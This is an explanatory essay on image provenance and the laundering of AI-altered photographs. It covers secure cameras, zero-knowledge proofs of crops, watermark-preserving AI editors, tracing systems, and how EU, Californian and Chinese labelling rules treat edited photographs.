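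A fully protected phone can still photograph a screen. Depth sensing can help detect this because screens and prints are flat, unlike a street. If a camera measures the distance to many points and signs the measurements with the picture, software can check whether the points all lie in one plane. Sony's signing cameras for news organisations record depth information with the photograph for this purpose. This is a more thorough version of Friedman's focusing distance, and it doesn't rely on someone noticing the problem by eye. But a poster in a genuine photograph is also flat, and a distant skyline may look flat to the sensor. The depth readings also need a protected path to the chip, or someone could supply false ones.

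Secure capture mainly makes it harder to pass off an AI picture as a photograph. It also helps when someone runs a real photograph through an AI model and uses the synthetic copy to discredit the original. Young and colleagues argue that only a digital signature on the original gives trustworthy protection against this tactic. If the protest photographer still has the signed camera file, the redrawn version (c) does much less damage.

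### Proving a crop without showing the original

Even cropping a photo breaks the camera's signature, so under C2PA readers have to trust the program that signs the cropped version. A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for this trust. It convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Suppose the signed protest photograph shows, at its left edge, a woman who would be in danger if the police recognised her. The newspaper crops her out and publishes the result with a proof. Greiner, Mowery and Soni (2026), in *HyperVerITAS*, write the statement to be proved as

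P = T(I) and Verify(k, I, s) = 1

Here, I is the original, s is the camera's signature on it, k is the camera's public key, T is the edit and P is the published picture. Readers see P, T and k, while the newspaper keeps I and s secret. Readers learn that the newspaper has an original the camera signed and that this crop of it gives exactly the published picture, but not who stood at the edge.

A crop is easy to write as arithmetic. Take a row of four pixels with the values 10, 20, 30 and 40, and keep the middle two:

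P = A · I, where A has the rows (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0), so P = (20, 30)

Each row of A picks out one pixel. With a fixed list of numbers e added, the formula P = A · I + e also covers whiting out a face. A crop followed by a conversion to greyscale has the same form, so one proof can cover both. In a greyscale conversion, e holds the rounding errors. An earlier system, VerITAS, published these errors, and Greiner and colleagues warn that someone could use them to closely reconstruct the original. Their own system keeps e secret and proves only that its values are small.

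To make the proof, the newspaper's software first commits to the secret pixel values, fixing them without revealing them. It then answers random checks on the equations. If even one published pixel did not match, the answers would almost certainly fail the checks.

Proving that the camera signed the original takes more work than proving the crop. The signature covers a hash of the whole file, and proving a common hash such as SHA-256 for a 90-megabyte file takes far too much computation. Greiner and colleagues use a simpler hash that multiplies the pixel values by a public matrix. This hash is secure only for small numbers, so the proof must also show that every pixel value lies between 0 and 255. Camera makers would have to add the hash to their products, which Greiner and colleagues think is reasonable to expect because Sony and Leica are already building signatures into cameras.

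### What the proofs cost

These proofs have improved quickly. *ZK-IMG* (Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022) needed up to 15.7 GB of memory to prove edits to HD pictures, which have about one megapixel. *VIMz* (Dziembowski, Ebrahimi and Hassanizadeh, 2025) proved edits to 33-megapixel pictures by splitting each edit into many small steps and folding the proofs of those steps into one, so the computer needs only enough memory for a single step.

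Greiner and colleagues compared their system with VIMz and TilesProof-MT on a laptop with 36 GB of memory. Each system had to prove that a picture was a half-size crop of a signed 33-megapixel original.

| System | Making the proof | Peak memory | Checking the proof | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperVerITAS | 6.7 minutes | 27.4 GB | 63 seconds | 363 MB |
| TilesProof-MT | 30 minutes | 3.1 GB | 5 minutes | 129 KB |
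| VIMz | 1 hour 52 minutes | 9.4 GB | 0.5 seconds | 11 KB |

VerITAS ran out of memory on anything larger than about four megapixels.

HyperVerITAS makes proofs the fastest, but each proof is more than three times the size of the uncompressed picture. VIMz would probably suit a newspaper's website better, because the newspaper makes each proof once and thousands of readers may check it. However, a picture desk covering breaking news may not want to wait two hours for a VIMz proof. Another version of HyperVerITAS produces proofs of about 50 KB, but on the laptop it could only handle pictures of up to eight megapixels. VIMz also hides which camera signed the original and who edited it, which could protect a photographer at risk.

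If the original contains nothing sensitive, the newspaper can publish it with its signature and let checkers repeat the crop. Kang and colleagues found that repeating an edit could take longer than checking a proof of it.

Most publishers also compress photographs, which invalidates the camera's signature too, as Zhang, Zhou and Bünz (2026) point out in *Verifiable Compression of Images*. A practical system therefore has to prove the compression as well as the crop. *JPEGs Just Got Snipped* (2025) describes a lighter type of signature for JPEG files that survives cropping but no other edits.

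### What a permitted edit can still hide

With these proofs, a dishonest editor can't substitute an AI picture for the signed original, and a real photograph keeps its link to the camera after routine editing. However, if the camera signed a photograph of a screen, the proof will still link the published picture to that photograph.

Greiner and colleagues built their prototype for cropping and greyscale. Edits made by an AI tool, such as erasing a litter bin, are much harder to define. The same arithmetic could in principle prove that every pixel outside a stated rectangle matches the signed original, since this, like cropping, only involves selecting pixels. That proof would be stronger than a C2PA list of altered regions, for which readers rely on the signer, but neither would help much with a fully redrawn picture.

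A valid proof can also accompany a misleading crop. Cropping out half of a picture can hide the line of police that a crowd is facing, or the empty square around a small rally. The proof keeps the missing half secret by design, so readers can't judge whether the crop was fair.

*Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Awan and Collomosse, 2026) applies the idea to the signed record itself. If a photographer removes the location from a C2PA record to protect a source, readers can't check where the photo was taken. Under the proposed scheme, the photographer would replace the location with a proof that it lies within a certain distance of a public landmark, such as a parliament building. Readers could then confirm the general area without learning the exact location. The proof is reliable only if the camera measured the location correctly and put it in the signed part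 of the record.

### An editor that keeps the newspaper's watermark

Yang and colleagues showed that AI editors can make a photographer's watermark hard to read. In *Are Watermarked Images Editable?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) retrained the watermark's decoder on edited pictures. Even after training on up to 3,200 edits, the decoder found the mark in at most 23.3% of the edited bedroom pictures, about as many as before. This supports the earlier argument that no decoder can restore the payload once the editor has discarded it.

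Wu and colleagues therefore retrained the editor. Their method, SafeMark, minimises

λ₁ · (difference from the ordinary edit) + λ₂ · (error in reading the watermark)

The first part keeps the edit close to what the unmodified editor would have produced, and the second penalises damage to the mark. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the two. For FLUX.1 Kontext, an editor with 12 billion parameters, the method trains only 26 million additional ones. These are active only in the last 6 of the 28 steps that produce a picture, after the layout is settled. Training used 50 pictures for each combination of watermark and picture collection.

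With the original editor, the detector found 16% to 75% of the watermarks after editing, depending on the watermark and the pictures. With SafeMark, it found 97.8% to 100%, at a false-alarm rate of about 1%. Each test set had only 30 pictures.

An editor that stamped the same mark on everything would also score well, so Wu and colleagues tested for this and found that the editor was copying the input's mark. At most 1.1% of pictures without a watermark appeared to gain one. When the input carried a random message that the editor had never seen in training, 92% to 99% of the message's bits came through correctly.

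Training takes a moderate amount of computation. It ran for 400 to 1,000 steps, at about 12 seconds each for two of the three watermarks, so the longest runs took roughly three hours on one graphics processor. The finished editor is no slower than before, although it softened some fine textures, such as brush strokes and rain. The larger obstacle is that the editing company has to choose to protect other people's marks. Wu and colleagues also trained a separate version for each watermark, but a public editor would have to handle many at once.

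SafeMark addresses the case where an AI company's mark replaces a newspaper's. It could also help readers who find an AI watermark on a real photograph, because the newspaper's mark would point them to the original. But in the test, the watermark also survived an instruction to turn a church into a medieval castle. If someone used the AI editor to put a knife in a protester's hand, the newspaper's mark would remain on the false picture. Readers would have to understand that the mark shows where the picture started, not that the newspaper approved the result.

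### Tracing a redrawn picture to its source

A publisher can also try to recognise its pictures after editing has damaged the watermark. A search for similar pictures will often find the right photograph, but it can't show whether the edited copy came from the published, watermarked version or from an unmarked one. *ScopeBind* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to distinguish the two cases.

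The publisher stores both the original x and the watermarked release w. An encoder E turns each picture into a list of numbers that describes it. For an edited picture y, the system computes

d = E(w) − E(x) and e = E(y) − E(x)

The first difference, d, is the direction in which watermarking moved the picture. If e extends more than halfway along d, the edited picture is closer to the published version than to the unmarked original. The system also measures the part of e at right angles to d. If that part is large, the picture probably shows something else, and somebody may have copied the watermark onto it. A trained classifier weighs the two measurements, and the system gives no answer when the evidence is poor.

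In the hardest of the main tests, a diffusion model heavily reconstructed each picture. ScopeBind still identified 153 of 160 photographs and 139 of 160 AI-generated pictures. A version that adjusted the watermarks to suit a closely related model identified 156 and 143. The standard version wrongly accepted 2 of 4,160 edited copies of unmarked originals and 1 of 2,240 pictures with a transplanted mark.

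Results were much worse with an unfamiliar model. After strong reconstruction by Stable Diffusion XL, the standard version identified only 29 of 160 photographs, and the adjusted version 23. The researchers did not test the system against attackers who know how it works. Each query takes about a second on a powerful graphics card, and each registered picture needs a little over a megabyte of storage. The identifiers have 16 bits, enough for 65,536 pictures, so a large news archive would need longer ones.

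ScopeBind could connect the redrawn protest picture to the newspaper's photograph, so that a fact-checker could compare them within minutes. It works only if the publisher watermarked and registered the photograph beforehand, which rules out cases like the Minneapolis frame, taken from a bystander's video. It also relies on the publisher's honesty, since a publisher can register a fake.

*Dual-Guard* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar register for AI-generated pictures. One watermark identifies the model, and a second depends on the content, so a checker can see which areas somebody changed later. On a test set of 2,400 samples, the system detected at least 99.9% of local alterations. This could help an AI company show that its model did not produce an offensive detail.

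### Recovering the input from the output

*Retrosynthesis of Synthetic Media for Explainable AI Provenance Forensics* (Lin, Chang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and tries to recover the input picture itself. Before the generator runs, an encoder makes small changes to the input. These changes affect the output so that a matching decoder can reconstruct the input from it.

To check a picture y, the company decodes a likely input x from it, feeds x back through the encoder and generator, and compares the new output F(x) with y. If they nearly match, the picture probably came from that generator.

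On 100 pictures of building façades, the recovered inputs had an average PSNR of 26, which means their pixel values typically differed from the true ones by about 13 on a scale of 255. A reader could easily recognise the scene. In the second part of the check, the average error was at most 13.3 for the system's own outputs and at least 33 for other pictures. Lin and colleagues set the threshold at 20 after seeing this gap, and reported 100% accuracy. The gap is encouraging, but any threshold inside it would have given a perfect score on the same pictures.

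The tests covered only Pix2Pix and CycleGAN, older models that perform one fixed conversion and take no written instructions. The output of a current image-editing model also depends on an instruction and random noise, so a checker might need both to repeat an edit.

If this method worked on current editors, it would help with laundering in both directions. Readers could see the blurry photograph behind a sharpened picture, or the AI picture behind an apparently ordinary edit. They would still need to find out where the recovered picture came from. Like C2PA's thumbnails, the method could also expose faces that a newspaper had blurred with the tool.

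### Checks before an editor signs

The easiest proposal to implement is for an editing app to examine a picture before it signs the result. Google Photos already does something similar. According to Lynch and Hanna, the app can validate a JPEG's C2PA record, and it adds to an existing record after any edit, with or without AI. If the picture has no record, the app writes one only when the edit uses AI. So someone who crops an unlabelled AI picture does not get a newly signed record that could be mistaken for evidence of human work. This is a sensible way to limit laundering, and it takes almost no extra effort.

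An AI editor could also check the input for other companies' watermarks and record what it finds. This would move Nemecek and colleagues' joint check earlier, before the editor's own changes weaken the input's watermark. It would work well with a mark limited to the altered area, like Amazon's, because the mark would show what the model changed and the record would describe the rest. However, the editor would need access to other companies' detectors, and anyone who removed the watermark first would defeat the check. Refusing marked pictures altogether would be a mistake, because some are real photographs sharpened with AI.

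These checks are easier to trust in an online editor, which runs on the company's own servers, than in a program on a user's PC. Young and colleagues expect that signing on ordinary devices will leave some AI content without a record and some real content marked as synthetic. They worry that such errors could damage the reputation of the more secure online systems.

The word "attestation" can be confusing here. Google's Key Attestation certifies a phone and an app, and Young and colleagues use "attestation-style services" for checks that the expected signing program is running unmodified. Neither is input attestation, because a file from fully attested software can still have an input that nobody has checked.

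### Staged scenes and people without approved cameras

Even the best secure camera will sign a photograph of a staged protest, with correct depth readings, and it cannot certify the origin of archived photographs that were never signed.

The more serious objection is that people without approved devices may be disbelieved when they tell the truth. Google's approach makes this concern more pressing. Lynch and Hanna cite research showing that when only AI content is labeled, people wrongly assume everything else is free of AI. Lynch and Hanna would instead divide media into items with verifiable proof of how they were made and items without it. People could then make the opposite mistake and treat everything without proof as fake.

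The risk depends on adoption. Suppose 5% of genuine photographs have a secure camera record, and 0.05% of fakes obtain one through a photographed screen or a faulty camera. A valid record then multiplies the odds that a picture is genuine by 0.05 / 0.0005 = 100. A missing record multiplies them by 0.95 / 0.9995, or about 0.95, so readers learn almost nothing from it when adoption is this low.

If 90% of genuine photographs had a record and nothing else changed, a missing record would multiply the odds that a picture is genuine by about 0.1. Readers would have a good statistical reason to doubt an unsigned picture, but they would often be wrong about witnesses whose phones can't sign. The harm to these witnesses would grow as more people adopted secure capture.

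Wider access to secure capture would reduce the harm. Biometric Update's *ZCAM app brings cryptographic proof to photos for KYC, fraud use cases* describes a free iPhone app from the company Succinct that adds a cryptographic proof when someone takes a picture. People who can't afford a new camera can use it if they have an iPhone. Young and colleagues want secure capture to be broadly available, including where internet access is unreliable. They also call for better media literacy so that people don't dismiss genuine media for lacking a provenance record.

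Newsrooms can also verify a picture in ways that do not depend on the witness's phone, as AFP did with the pilot in Kuwait. This is slow, but it is the only kind of check discussed here that could expose a staged protest.

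## What the law requires a mark to say about the input

Those proposals are voluntary, but laws in the EU, California and China require AI companies to mark what their tools produce. The laws' effect on input laundering depends largely on whether the mark must distinguish an invented scene from a real photograph that AI altered, and also on whether anyone must preserve what was already known about the input.

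### One mark for two kinds of content in the EU

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that put generative AI systems on the market under their own name, to mark images, video, audio and text in a machine-readable form and make them detectable as "artificially generated or manipulated". The duty began on 2 August 2026. An amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). It gave systems already on the market until 2 December (Lewis Silkin, 2026), so older photo editors must now comply too. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though small companies face the lower of the two.

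The law requires a mark to show that content is "artificially generated or manipulated", so one mark can serve for both kinds. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that manipulated content starts from something that already exists, "whether synthetic or not", and that a mixture of AI and human material counts. A provider can put the same mark on a redrawn photograph of a real protest and on a picture of an invented one. Providers don't have to keep a full provenance chain, though the Commission notes that such records may help people tell authentic content from AI content.

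The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission said in *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption in all languages. The Commission's website now describes them as adopted and offers translations (*Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026)).

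### When an edit is too small to mark

Article 50(2) has two exceptions that matter for photographs. One covers AI that assists with standard editing, which the Commission describes as preparing existing content for publication without generating new content. The other covers AI that does not substantially alter the input or its meaning.

The Commission's examples of exempt edits include minor cropping, sharpening, noise reduction, removing dust spots, blurring faces and colourising black-and-white pictures. Providers must mark face replacements, changes to a person's body shape or skin colour, and the removal or insertion of objects when this "changes meaning and substance of the content". The draft was stricter. It required a mark for object removal, colourising and AI translation, according to Covington, another law firm.

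Under the final wording, erasing the litter bin from the protest photograph is probably exempt because the picture still shows the same protest, but erasing a gun from a police officer's hand is not. The two edits could use the same tool and affect the same number of pixels, so the software would have to determine what each object means in the picture.

Sharpening is harder to classify. Someone asked an AI tool for a clearer version of the Minneapolis frame, which is an edit on the exempt list, but the tool returned a picture in which an agent had no head. Whether that edit needs a mark depends on whether it is judged by the request or by the result. The Commission calls for assessing case by case whether an edit is substantial. A company that handles millions of pictures a day can't have a person assess each one, and it risks a fine if its software misses a substantial change.

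The simplest solution is to mark everything, as several large companies already do. The exceptions remove the duty to mark small edits but do not forbid marking them, so they do little to keep AI marks off real photographs.

The exceptions can also leave synthetic pictures unmarked. In the notation y = F(x, p), they depend on how far the output y differs from the input x, not on whether x was a genuine photograph. For example, providers don't have to mark pictures that their tools generated before 2 August 2026, and an AI tool that later crops one of those pictures slightly doesn't have to mark it either.

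### What the code of practice adds

The Act leaves the technical details to a voluntary code. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out measures that companies can follow to demonstrate compliance. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the code adequate, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. A company that doesn't sign has to show that its own methods are good enough.

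For most images, signatories must use both signed metadata and a watermark. The metadata must record "whether the content is AI-generated or manipulated". A single statement that the content is one or the other appears to be enough, because a later measure only encourages signatories to record the type of edit, such as object removal. Someone looking at the retouched protest photograph would learn far more from "object removal" than from the compulsory statement.

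The code also encourages signatories to record the content's origin across different tools. IPTC (2026) takes this to mean C2PA records and a related metadata standard. WITNESS (2026) named the integrity of the provenance chain as one of four areas that needed strengthening in the second draft. Recording origin across tools is still optional in the final code.

The rule on existing marks is stronger. When someone feeds marked content into an AI tool, the signatory must make its best efforts to keep the metadata marking as far as technically feasible, provided the marking follows an open standard. The signatory may change or replace metadata when necessary to keep the information accurate after processing. A compliant editor should therefore not discard a C2PA label that identifies a picture as AI-generated, which would prevent the simplest way of making an AI picture look like an ordinary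 edit.

It is less clear whether the camera's record on the protest photograph gets the same protection. The rule refers to metadata markings on "input data", which could include the camera's record, but elsewhere in this part of the code a marking is a sign that AI made or altered something. An earlier draft was broader and, as Mondaq describes it, included a duty to keep marks and other provenance signals on reused inputs. The final rule covers only metadata, so an editing tool that makes a newspaper's watermark unreadable would not break it. The tools in Yang and colleagues' experiment often made watermarks unreadable.

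Signatories may keep fingerprints or logs as a supplement, but must limit them to output data. Bontcheva and colleagues add that this creates no general commitment to retain prompts. The limit protects people who upload private pictures and journalists who need to protect a source. It also means a fact-checker can't expect these logs to contain the blurry original of a sharpened photograph.

### Detectors and visible labels

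Signatories must offer a free detector, although small providers may charge heavy users. Fact-checkers, the media and researchers get unlimited free access. The detector must show whether its result comes from metadata or a watermark, and any further information in the mark. Showing which part of the picture AI changed is optional.

People can also download the result as a signed file that includes the time of the check and a hash of the picture. Anyone could have asked for such a file when Erfan Kouchari's accusers posted unexplained heatmaps of the Tehran photographs.

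The EU's visible labels better distinguish the two kinds of content. Article 50(4) requires deployers, the organisations and professionals who use AI systems, to visibly label deep fakes. The Act defines these as AI-generated or manipulated images, audio or video that resemble real subjects and falsely appear authentic. The hidden mark alone is not enough. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a page of questions and answers, mentions an optional EU icon in three variants. According to the law firm Philip Lee, one is for fully AI-generated content and another is for human-made content partly modified with AI, such as an authentic photograph with a politician's face swapped in.

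The newspaper would probably not need an icon for erasing the litter bin. The European Commission says that removing a passer-by from the background may be too minor a change to create a deep fake. It is more cautious about journalism, where substantial AI editing of the background beyond normal editorial practice may affect how authentic the picture seems. Erasing the line of police behind a crowd would be that kind of edit.

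Private individuals do not have to add visible labels when they use AI for purely personal purposes, even if they post a deep fake on social media. Many misleading enhancements may start this way. Platforms that only distribute other people's content are not deployers, and the Commission merely encourages them to preserve marks. The law firm Slaughter and May finds "limited comfort" in the code's assumptions about what happens to content online.

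### California's duties on platforms and cameras

California's AI Transparency Act puts more responsibility on platforms. Young and colleagues summarised it in January 2026, when lawmakers were still amending it. From August 2026, providers of generative AI systems would have to put a hidden disclosure in all AI-generated or altered content, with details such as the provider's name, the system's version, the creation date and a unique identifier. They would also have to give users the option of a visible disclosure and offer a public detection tool.

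All these details describe the tool and when it was used. If the Act applies to the program that erased the litter bin, the disclosure has to show which system altered the photograph and when, but not what the system removed or that a signing camera took the original. The provider's duty has no exception for standard editing like the EU's, so a trivial edit could require the same disclosure as an invented scene.

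From January 2027, large platforms must look for provenance data that follows widely adopted specifications, keep it as far as technically feasible, and let users inspect it. Their interface must also disclose data that reliably indicates that an AI system generated or substantially altered the content, or that a capture device recorded it. From the same month, sites that host generative AI systems may not knowingly offer a system that fails to add lasting disclosures.

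If the editor keeps the camera's record of the retouched photograph and adds its own, the platform duty should let readers see both. But Young and colleagues list no duty for the editor to keep the record of a file it opens. The EU code protects some metadata inside the editor but only encourages platforms to preserve it, while California protects it on the platform but lets the editor discard it. A photograph is most likely to keep its history if a company applies both sets of rules everywhere.

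Companies that make cameras, phones and voice recorders for sale in California must, for devices produced from 2028 on, give users the option of adding provenance data to what they capture. This should increase the number of photographs with a signed or recorded origin, though the rule doesn't cover older phones.

### China's labels for producers and distributors

China regulated AI-altered content before the other two did. Its regulation on "deep synthesis" requires service providers to keep logs and to attach symbols to content that AI has generated or edited. If the content might confuse or mislead the public, providers must also label it conspicuously. The regulation's definition of deep synthesis covers image enhancement and repair, so a tool that only sharpens a photograph is not clearly exempt.

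The Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require the tool to write a hidden label into the file's metadata. The label must identify the content as AI-generated or synthesised and include the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. None of these required entries describes the input. The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them.

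People who post AI content must declare it, and platforms must check the metadata of what they distribute. The platform then uses one of three notices:

- If the metadata identifies the file as AI content, the platform tells the public that it is AI-generated or synthesised.
- If there is no such metadata but the user declares AI content, the notice describes the file as possibly AI-generated.
- If there is neither metadata nor a declaration but the platform detects other traces of AI, the notice describes the file as suspected AI content.

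These three grades reflect how sure the platform is that AI was involved, not how much AI changed. Erasing a litter bin from the protest photograph is unlikely to mislead anyone, so the editing tool could add only a hidden label. The platform could still give the photograph its most definite public notice when somebody posts it. A fabricated protest image from a tool that adds no label might receive only the "suspected" notice, or none.

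Platforms also add their own name or code and a reference number to the metadata, which shows an investigator who distributed the file. Neither the EU nor California requires a record of this, but even with it, the file's recorded history still begins with the AI tool.

The measures forbid people to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide labels, or to harm others' lawful rights through improper labelling. The ban on improper labelling might apply to someone who made a trivial AI edit to a real photograph so that the label would discredit it. That case would be hard to make, because the label would be accurate and the harm would come from what people said about it. A government that wanted to discredit the photograph would also be unlikely to enforce the rule against itself.

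### The retouched photograph under each law

The table assumes that the editing tool falls within each law and that the photograph had a valid camera record.

| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the tool mark the photograph after erasing the litter bin? | Probably not | Yes | Yes, with a hidden label |
| What would a compulsory mark disclose? | "Generated or manipulated", if the edit were substantial | Provider, system version, date and identifier | AI content, provider and reference number |
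| Must the mark separate an altered photograph from an invented scene? | No | No | No |
| Must the tool record that it started from a photograph? | No | No | No |
| Who must keep earlier records? | Code signatories, for some metadata | Large platforms, from 2027 | Nobody may maliciously remove AI labels, but camera records have no specific protection |

A tool that writes a full C2PA record would go further than all three laws require.

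### The dispute over mandatory marks

Young and colleagues support wider use of provenance marks but warn that some mandates could make the information people see less reliable. They are most concerned about requiring platforms to find and display any data that follows widely adopted specifications. Ordinary unsigned photo metadata can meet that description, so a platform could display a false date or location in an interface the law required it to build.

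They also object to California's requirement that disclosures be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", which current technology can't achieve. A beginner can remove a visible mark, and a skilled attacker can remove a hidden one. They add that a visible mark may stop people from opening the more reliable signed record. Microsoft helped found C2PA and benefits if lawmakers favour signed records, but the objection to unsigned metadata doesn't depend on that interest. Horshack's pug shows that signatures wouldn't solve the whole problem either.

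The EU code has a similar weakness. Signatories must keep their signing keys confidential unless the way the system is used doesn't allow it, such as when a model runs on someone's own computer. A person who extracts the key from such a model could sign an untouched photograph as AI-generated. Checking tools could reject marks made with these keys, but they would then also reject the model's accurate marks.

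An unreliable mark can still be useful if people know how far to trust it. Bontcheva and colleagues make this argument about text. The code requires a watermark on free-form text of more than 200 tokens, even though it may be less reliable there than in very long text. To limit the harm, companies may restrict the text detector to verified experts, for whom the results "may still provide valuable information". For images, the code uses two layers of marking, so one can survive when the other fails. The AI Act requires marks to be robust only as far as is technically feasible, so a company doesn't break the law merely because a determined attacker removes its watermark.

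This is a good argument for marks, since a fact-checker with a weak clue is better off than one with none. It is less convincing when platforms automatically show the same clue to millions of people. Restricting access would reduce that risk for images too, but the code requires a public detector for images that the public may see.

Young and colleagues want lawmakers to require the methods that are ready now and raise the requirements as the methods improve, rather than wait for perfect technology. They also recommend detailed provenance where practical, because it is otherwise hard to determine whether an edit was material. Under the EU's exception, a company has to decide that before anyone sees the picture. With a record of the edit, an editor or a judge could decide instead.
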